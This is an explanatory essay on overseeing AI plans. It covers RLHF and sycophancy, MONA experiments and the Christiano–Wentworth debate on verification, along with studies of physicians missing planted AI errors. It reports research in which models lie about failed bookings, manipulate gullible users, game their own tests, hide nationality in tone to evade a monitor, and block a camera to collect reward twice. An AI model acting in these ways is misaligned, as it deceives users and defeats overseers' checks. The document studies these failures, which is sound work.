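Software also has trouble detecting steering. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a test of methods for detecting hidden intentions in LLMs, concludes that current safeguards cannot reliably protect users. One difficulty is that nobody knows how common steering is. If one recommendation in 1,000 is steered, a detector that catches 90% of steered recommendations but also flags 5% of the rest will raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 recommendations, and about 50 of them will be false. A reviewer who investigates these alarms will soon learn to ignore them.

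### How training on approval rewards plans that look good

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare an LLM's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can learn any flaw in the raters' judgements. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the LLM may learn to agree much more often, a habit known as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in people's comparisons enters the reward model and grows in the trained LLM.

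An early experiment with human judges seemed to show that RLHF also makes errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Judges assessed outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised the judges' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that judges caught fell from 59% to 35% in one version of the reading task, from 53% to 30% in another, and from 70% to 52% for programs. The models learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests a judge was likely to try.

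That evidence now looks weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding correct. When the researchers repeated one version of the reading task with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and there was no more reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer would not want. They did not repeat the human study, the other version of the reading task or the programming task, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

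The failed replication helps show when approval is safe to reward. When the reward model had access to the passage, a correct answer was the better way to get a high score, but without the passage only persuasion could raise the score. A clinician who rates treatment plans without opening the patient's record is in the same position as the reward model without the passage.

Approval from users has already caused trouble in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became more sycophantic and sometimes validated doubts or urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new reward, combined with other changes, probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly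 off, but the company released it because its other evaluations looked good and trial users liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from AIs playing users. The model learned to respond to failed bookings by lying that they had succeeded, or by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. It also learned to leave out the bad consequences when users wondered whether to try something harmful, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings.

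In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to manipulate gullible users even when they made up only 2% of users, while treating the rest properly. A checker who sampled 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gullible user (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag the trained models. When the researchers used another AI to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

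This may be the closest these experiments come to showing an aim acquired in training. But the model manipulated users where that had earned good ratings and behaved well elsewhere, as we would expect if it had only learned to seek approval. To show that it had an aim of its own, researchers would need to find it steering people even when that lowered its ratings.

### MONA: approval of each step, with no reward for what follows

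When steering spans several steps, training has an extra way to reinforce it, because an early step can set up a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes this extra way even if the overseer never notices the steering.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose each action so as to maximise the reward for that action plus all the rewards expected later:

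r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, the system maximises only

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the current step will be for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted because no later reward flows back to the current step. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer thinks ahead, and must do so without observing how the step turns out.

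Suppose a system summarises a patient's options and then recommends one, and each step gets a score that includes any approval. An honest summary scores 0.6, and the recommendation that follows scores 0.5. A slanted summary looks a little odd and scores 0.5, but it makes the clinician so receptive that the next recommendation scores 1.0. With γ set to 1, ordinary training compares the totals, 1.1 and 1.5, and favours the slanted summary. MONA compares only the first-step scores, 0.6 and 0.5, and favours the honest summary, even though nobody has detected the slant.

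Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal diagrams. A system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current approval. If the slanted summary had impressed the overseer and scored 0.7, the system would have learned the slant under MONA too.

#### Three experiments

The first experiment gave a Gemini 1.5 Flash model a programming problem. The model wrote test cases, then a program, and the program's score depended on passing the model's own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had never seen. Using the same rewards, MONA produced a model with a lower measured reward and better programs. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training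 had room to improve it.)

The second experiment is closer to hidden steering. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on nationality through tone. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a summary praising a very low debt-to-income ratio, while an English teacher with identical figures got one warning of "very little disposable income".

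Neither summary mentioned nationality, and the monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's performance hardly changed.

In the third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one block into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and collect the reward twice, while with MONA it learned to deliver one block. The more future steps the training took into account, the more often the agent learned to cheat.

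All three settings were small and built to bring out the problem, and the two with language models had only two steps each. They show that the mechanism works, but not how it would perform on a plan with dozens of steps and a human overseer.

#### What it costs

Using MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would have given it a low score. MONA could still produce better plans than people can, because the overseer only has to recognise a good step, not invent it. But those plans would not include the kind Yudkowsky considers necessary, whose merit people cannot see in advance.

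The MONA model lost little performance in the loan experiment, coming close to the best score possible without nationality. In the grid world, the loss depended on the quality of the overseer's approval. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the overseer's judgements, the fully short-sighted agent failed at the task, and they had to let it look several steps ahead to restore its performance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

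Basing approval on results to recover some of the lost performance can bring the steering back. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and seeing how well the decision turned out. The summaries soon carried nationality in their tone again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the premise that the more approval depends on outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. A developer who rewards a treatment planner for how its patients fare would therefore need some other protection against steering.

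MONA also does not address aims that a system acquired elsewhere in its training, or any slant that fits within a single step. A complete treatment plan in one document counts as one step, however many drugs and tests it lists. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In the memory clinic, the system could propose a drug and a six-week test, and propose the higher dose only once the result is in.

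## Is a plan easier to check than to make?

Yudkowsky's case against relying on human approval assumes that checking a plan is nearly as hard as making it. MONA assumes instead that an overseer can recognise a good step without being able to invent it.

Checking is easiest in mathematics. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a program can then check that each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The program rejects a wrong step however persuasive it is, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. People are more likely to miss a wrong step. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

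A person still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and check that it means what it should. That is manageable when the statement is short. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The equivalent for a treatment plan would be a formal statement of everything the patient wants.

### A plan that a program can check

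Computer scientists have a model of planning in which a program can check a plan much as it checks a proof. The model comes from STRIPS, a planning system that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1971. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a version in which a state is a list of the facts that are currently true, and any other fact counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from an initial state to one where the goal holds.

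If S is the current state, an action whose preconditions hold changes it to

(S ∪ A) \ D

where A is the set of facts that the action makes true and D is the set that it makes false. The symbol ∪ adds facts to the list and \ removes them.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, needs a hernia repair. The surgeon must wait for the drug to wear off, and the patient must resume it after the surgery. Four facts are enough for a simple model of this. The patient starts on warfarin, and the goal is "hernia repaired" and "on warfarin".

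| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop warfarin | On warfarin | – | On warfarin | No facts true |
| Wait five days | Not on warfarin | Worn off | – | Worn off |
| Test the blood | Worn off | Clotting normal | – | Worn off, clotting normal |
| Operate | Clotting normal, not on warfarin | Hernia repaired | – | Worn off, clotting normal, hernia repaired |
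| Restart warfarin | Hernia repaired, not on warfarin | On warfarin | Worn off, clotting normal | Hernia repaired, on warfarin |

A validator is a program that checks plans. It goes down the table one row at a time, comparing each action's preconditions with the current state and then updating the state. Here every precondition holds and the last state satisfies the goal, so the plan passes. If the operation came before the test, the validator would find "clotting normal" false and reject the plan.

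In Bylander's version, an action whose preconditions fail has no effect. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which every action's preconditions must hold. The stricter definition suits a hospital better, because an instruction given at the wrong moment can do harm.

Now suppose the patient has a mechanical heart valve. Clots form easily on these valves, so five days without protection could cause a stroke. The validator still passes the plan because none of the four facts concerns the valve.

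An engineer could add a fifth fact, "mechanical valve", and make its absence a precondition for simply stopping warfarin. The validator would then reject the plan at its first step if the patient's file recorded the valve. If the file didn't mention it, the validator would treat the fact as false and pass the plan again.

### How much harder it is to find a plan

With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, which is 16 in the hernia example but more than 10³⁰ with 100 facts. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, since a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

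The first of the proof's two parts shows that the memory is sufficient. Bylander observes that a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would shorten it. It therefore has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A program can check whether some plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another by trying every state as the halfway point and running the same check on each half. The program reuses its memory for each attempt, and N halves at every level, so it needs to store only about n states at a time, though it may still take too long to be practical.

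Bylander shows that the problem is as hard as any in the class by translating an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a planning problem. Three actions represent each possible move of the computer, and a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. Planning stays this hard even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

Checking a given plan takes much less computation than finding one. Applying one action takes time at most proportional to the number of facts, n, so checking a plan of L actions takes roughly L × n operations. For a plan with 1,000 steps and 100 facts, that is about 100,000 operations, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that, in a richer planning language, a program can also check a given sequence of state changes in polynomial time.

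These results have limits even within the model. Checking a plan takes time polynomial in its length, but the plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves (2³⁰ − 1), although the procedure for solving it fits in a few lines. The hardness result also concerns the worst case, and many real planning problems are easy. Surgeons, for example, can schedule a hernia repair without searching through 2ⁿ states. Bylander also makes the customary assumption that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution.

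A more practical limit is that a valid plan may not be a good one. Deciding whether some plan reaches the goal in k steps or fewer is PSPACE-complete too, so a validator that quickly confirms a plan cannot also quickly confirm that no shorter one exists. A patient who asks whether there is a better option is therefore asking a harder question than whether the plan works. Edelkamp and colleagues ran into this difficulty with very simple problems, in which every action has one precondition and one effect. With six yes-or-no facts, they found a problem whose shortest plan takes 39 actions. Anyone could check those actions by hand, but the computer needed about two weeks to verify that no such problem with six facts requires a longer plan.

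Validators are standard tools in planning research. Entrants in one planning competition produced more than 5,000 plans, far too many to check by hand, so the organisers used VAL, a validator described by Howey, Long and Fox (2004). Validators can also have faults. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that VAL's code contains many optimisations for speed, which sometimes make it hard to tell whether the program follows the planning language's intended meaning.

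### Why the advantage shrinks in the world

A patient who had a stroke on the fourth day could still meet the goal in the hernia example, "hernia repaired" and "on warfarin". Adding "no stroke" to the goal would help, but it would still leave out pain, cost and the possibility that the patient would rather live with a small hernia. A validator compares the plan only with the stated goal, so it can't reject a plan for anything the goal leaves out.

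Missing facts cause similar problems. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of robots that handle objects over many steps. It describes tasks with hidden preconditions, as well as valid plans that still lead to unsafe movements. A robot that misunderstands an instruction may seem to do well for several steps, until it touches something and the mistake causes a physical failure.

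The number of cases to check also grows quickly with the number of unknown facts. If ten yes-or-no facts about a patient are unknown, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible starting states, and a plan that must work regardless must succeed from all of them. Actions can have more than one outcome too. In the table, the blood test always shows normal clotting, but a real test may show abnormal clotting, and the plan has no step for that.

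Many results also come too late to help the checker. A clinician who approves 20 plans a week and learns each result after a year will have approved about 1,000 plans before the first result arrives. Even then, the clinician can learn little from a few results. If one way of managing warfarin led to a serious complication in 1% of patients and another in 2%, a clinician would not notice the difference from memory. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

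Finally, nobody observes what a rejected plan would have done. If a clinician refuses to stop a patient's warfarin for an operation and the patient does well, the patient might have done equally well, or better, with the operation. False rejections therefore leave almost no evidence. A randomised trial can compare the average results of two policies, but it cannot show what would have happened to this patient. Researchers often ask experts to judge the plans instead, but experts can disagree, as on-site and retrospective reviewers did in Nigeria.

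### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking. He argues that in nearly every field of research and development, evaluating work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. Someone can tell whether a graphics processor is good by running experiments on it, without knowing how to build one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives similar examples, such as a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though anyone can quickly see that it works.

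Christiano attaches conditions to some of his examples. To judge software, the checker should be able to use it, get a clear explanation of how it works and ask for good tests. To judge a machine learning paper, the checker may need the code or an independent replication. A clinician with three minutes to read a treatment plan has none of these.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) says he thinks Christiano is badly wrong. He expects that if he picked a random item in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. For example, someone's neck may ache for months before they realise that their screen is at the wrong angle. Wentworth thinks much of an expert's skill is knowing what to pay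 attention to, and a buyer without that skill doesn't know what to check.

He also imagines a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. It fails, and one worker wonders whether they caused the failure. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the product fails 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Learning that it failed raises the chance that this worker made a mistake from 1% to only 1.6%. In the same way, people can learn little about any one step of a long plan from its outcome.

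#### Can the checker just send it back?

Wentworth's most formal example comes from computing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. Christiano replied that a checker doesn't need such a method. If it isn't obvious that a submitted program will stop, the checker can send it back and ask for a clearer one. A hospital could likewise reject any plan that its staff cannot understand, though it would lose some good ones.

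Wentworth objected that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for a plan that seems clear but has a hidden flaw. He thought that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either. He added that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching each fraud, not near-certainty.

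Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one missed plan could do. Suppose an AI submits ten bad plans and people have an independent 30% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch at least one is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), which might be enough to expose the system and get it fixed. But on average they will approve seven of the ten. A hospital might accept that risk for minor scheduling errors, but this kind of checking would be no use in Yudkowsky's scenarios, where the first serious failure kills everyone.

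Security flaws are a harder case for Christiano. A defender has to search the whole program for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere in it. He conceded this but pointed out that a claimed flaw is usually easy to check. When he looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, he found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once somebody explained them. This is why he hopes to use AI critics to help people oversee other AIs.

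Wentworth thought this evidence was weak, because people would mostly fail to notice the examples that could prove Christiano wrong. Christiano replied that researchers could look for flaws that take one, ten or 100 hours to confirm, and see how common they are. They could also settle some disputes by attacking the software. That seems better than arguing about whether perfectly hidden flaws exist. But another participant pointed out that finding and fixing one flaw after another does not show that none remain. A checker has much less reason to approve a plan when a critic finds nothing than to reject it when the critic finds a flaw.

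Christiano agrees that it is easier to fool evaluators who have little time than to do good work. But if they have a long time and well-informed critics, he expects that doing good work soon becomes the easier way to pass.

#### The air conditioner test

The two men tried to settle part of their disagreement with an experiment. Portable air conditioners with one hose blow indoor air outside, which draws warm outdoor air into the room. Wentworth considered them a good example of a product with a serious fault that buyers miss, since a second hose for about $20 avoids the problem. He ran his own air conditioner with one hose, then with a second made of cardboard, and measured the temperature around the room.

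Before the test, Wentworth predicted that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Christiano predicted 33–43%. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that the actual increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off, so most of the difference they measured was due to the building. Wentworth then compared each result with the room's temperature when the machine was off, and found that one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he hadn't planned it in advance.

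Even the better measurement didn't settle whether the product was bad. One critic calculated that with one hose, the room had reached about 66°F on a hot day, which was cool enough. Shops also sold two-hose models, so buyers who chose one hose might have wanted a cheaper machine.

The episode partly supports both men. Two careful people chose a misleading test for a household appliance, which supports Wentworth's view that knowing what to measure is difficult. But the test took only some thermometers, a cardboard tube and part of a day, which is far less work than designing an air conditioner. The feedback also came within hours, while for most medical and military plans it takes longer.

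#### Easier than making it, or easy enough?

Several replies to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objected that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, when Christiano had claimed only that it is easier than making. One reply said, for instance, that Christiano considers it hard to judge whether a job candidate is good. Another argued that hidden faults in a refrigerator matter to the dispute only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults.

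Wentworth also used the example of choosing a refrigerator to argue that comparisons with formal problems mislead people. He can't write a test for which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, and he couldn't check a supposed proof of the answer, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to know whether the proof's assumptions are right. More computing power wouldn't help with either. Software has a milder version of the problem, since formally describing everything a program should do can take as much work as writing it.

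Christiano's comparison seems right for most ordinary plans. A clinician can usually review a treatment plan in less time than it takes to write one, and can ask about anything unclear. But a hospital can't use the comparison to predict how many bad plans its staff will catch. Even if a plan takes an hour to write properly and only 20 minutes to check properly, a clinician who gets three minutes will still miss things. Wentworth's objection matters most when one missed flaw would be disastrous. He argues that delegation is unsafe if even one property essential to survival is hard to verify.

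### What makes a plan easier to check

Plans for changing a computer network are easier to check because engineers have tools that test in advance whether a change would cut off part of the network or break a rule. They can also try the change on a small part first and reverse it if something goes wrong. Even so, in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence for LLM systems was fairly strong for retrieving information and diagnosing faults, but much less complete for tasks closer to changing the network.

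The kind of evidence behind a check also matters. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence of safety. Ten successful trials cover only those ten cases, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions.

The table grades the features of a plan by how much they help a checker.

| Feature | Easy to check | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
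| Goal | A formal statement that covers everything people want | A measure that usually tracks the aim, such as blood pressure | Wishes that nobody has written down |
| Relevant facts | All in the model | In records that the checker can open | Known only to the patient, or to nobody |
| What the check must show | The plan reaches its goal in one known situation | The plan works well on average | The plan has no serious flaw, or no better plan exists |
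| Length | One step | Several steps with a review after each | Many steps that depend on each other, approved together |
| Feedback | Within minutes | Within weeks | After years, or never |
| Similar cases | Thousands | Dozens | None |
| Reversal | Quick and complete | Possible but costly | Impossible |
| How the proposer chose the plan | Without regard to whether the checker would approve | After training on people's approval | By searching for plans that pass the check |

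One feature in the last column can outweigh several in the first. The hernia plan has only five steps, surgeons have carried out thousands like it, and the blood test gives a quick result. None of that protects a patient whose valve is missing from the record. The plan's designer can make it easier to check by adding a question about heart valves and a rule for what to do if the blood test is abnormal. The question has to come before anyone stops the warfarin, because stopping it could cause a stroke that nobody can undo.

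## Do people notice when an AI's advice is wrong?

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting errors in an AI's advice and counting how many people catch. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit every draft before sending it. According to epocrates, they sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with the errors. That puts the catch rate at roughly 25–35%. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

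A count like this doesn't show how much the errors changed the physicians' decisions. To measure that, researchers need to compare them with a second group who get the same cases with sound advice.

### A trial with physicians trained in AI

Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and described it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both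 groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The scoring scheme, set out in advance in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and sensible next steps. The markers did not know which group a physician was in.

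The difference between those averages is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an effect of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The larger number comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores, such as differences between the physicians. With only 22 people in each group, chance can easily put slightly better diagnosticians in one of them. If the group with flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the other group when given the same advice, errors that lowered its scores by 14 points would produce an unadjusted gap of only 11.6. Adjustment also widened the gap in the accuracy of the top diagnosis, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

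Both versions average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, wrong advice cost about 28 points on each case where it appeared. By the same reasoning, the raw figures for the top diagnosis imply an accuracy of about 62% on the flawed cases, compared with about 90% when the advice was sound. So the physicians resisted many of the errors, but the course had not made them immune. (A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy.)

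### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would mislead physicians in this way. A misprint in a textbook might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the trial measured ordinary trust in a source that is usually right, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it. The trial can't settle this because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT.

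The control group that would decide it is one that receives the same errors, word for word, from what they believe is a human specialist. A fourth group would get the specialist's advice without errors. The part of the damage that is due to automation is then

(score with sound AI advice − score with flawed AI advice) − (score with sound human advice − score with flawed human advice)

If an error lowers scores by 14 points whether it comes from ChatGPT or the specialist, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If the specialist's error lowers them by only 5, the other 9 points of the drop with ChatGPT are due to automation.

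In an earlier experiment, researchers showed chest X-rays with advice attached to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. They varied both whether the advice was correct and whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a fellow radiologist. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that wrong advice misled all the groups of physicians regardless of its source. This supports the objection, at least for short pieces of written advice. The researchers also point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague and then talk it over, which is harder to do with an automated system.

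The wrong drug does a patient the same harm whether the bad advice came from an AI or a person, but the distinction matters for the remedy. If physicians trust all advice too readily, a course about the weaknesses of LLMs addresses only a small part of the problem.

### Patients whose recovery contradicts the AI

A checker who misses an error at first might still notice it when the results come in. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

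The AI's labels did not help predict recovery, because recovery rates were the same for both types. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
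| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The comparison between labels was also noisy, because the average physician treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, recovery rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance, so physicians who trusted the AI at the start had no overwhelming reason to stop.

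The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. On average, the physicians left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered. Vinas and colleagues define a drug's effectiveness as how much it raises the recovery rate. When 70% of patients recover without a drug, it can't raise the rate by more than 30 percentage points, yet the average ratings were 47 and 68. Some participants may have read the scale differently, but a drug that does nothing should score zero however they read it.

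Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been deferring sensibly rather than failing to learn. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and were not told whether the AI had been validated. The researchers think a label such as "experimental" might have made participants take the recoveries more seriously. They recruited the physicians through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors.

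Under either explanation, feedback helps less than one might expect when the advice determines which results people see. A clinic that gives a drug only to the patients an AI recommends will see many of them recover but will have few similar untreated patients to compare them with. To test the labels, the physicians would have needed to give and withhold the drug about equally often within each group, which few doctors would do with real patients outside a trial.

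### An AI that gets worse

The AI in those experiments was wrong from the start, but a reliable system can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds. The AI's reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

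Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Anyone who copied the AI throughout the last block would have scored zero, so the physicians must have overruled it more often than not. Yet only six of the 48 said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

Some arithmetic shows why a failing system can be hard to recognise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the physician is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

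ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

A physician who doesn't learn the correct answers can judge the AI only by how often the two agree.

| Physician's accuracy alone | Agreement when AI is 90% reliable | 60% reliable | 50% reliable | 0% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 70% | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 50% | 40% |

When the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the best of these three physicians goes from agreeing with it in about 16 of 20 cases to agreeing in 10. The weakest, who needs the AI most, goes from about 12 to 10, a drop that is easy to miss.

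This reasoning assumes that the physician forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. One group in the trial did so, but Neely reports no overall benefit. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 48 participants divided between the groups, some of that difference may be due to chance. The mismatched cues may also have led people to a wrong first answer that they then kept. The experiment covered a single diagnostic skill, 38% of participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

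### Expertise and a second source of evidence

Experience helps in most of these experiments, but by very different amounts. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none.

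| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right | AI wrong | Scans rated clear: no AI | False alarm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the aneurysm study, false alarms did not change how often the most experienced readers called a scan clear, but in the mammogram study, wrong suggestions misled highly experienced radiologists on more than half of the mammograms. The aneurysm percentages come from only 30 readings at each experience level, so the contrast between the two studies may be partly luck. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports smaller differences, with wrong feedback lowering accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

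Experts can compare an AI's advice with what they already know, but lay people have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also got an LLM's explanation in plain language. Without the explanation, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. With the explanation, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1.

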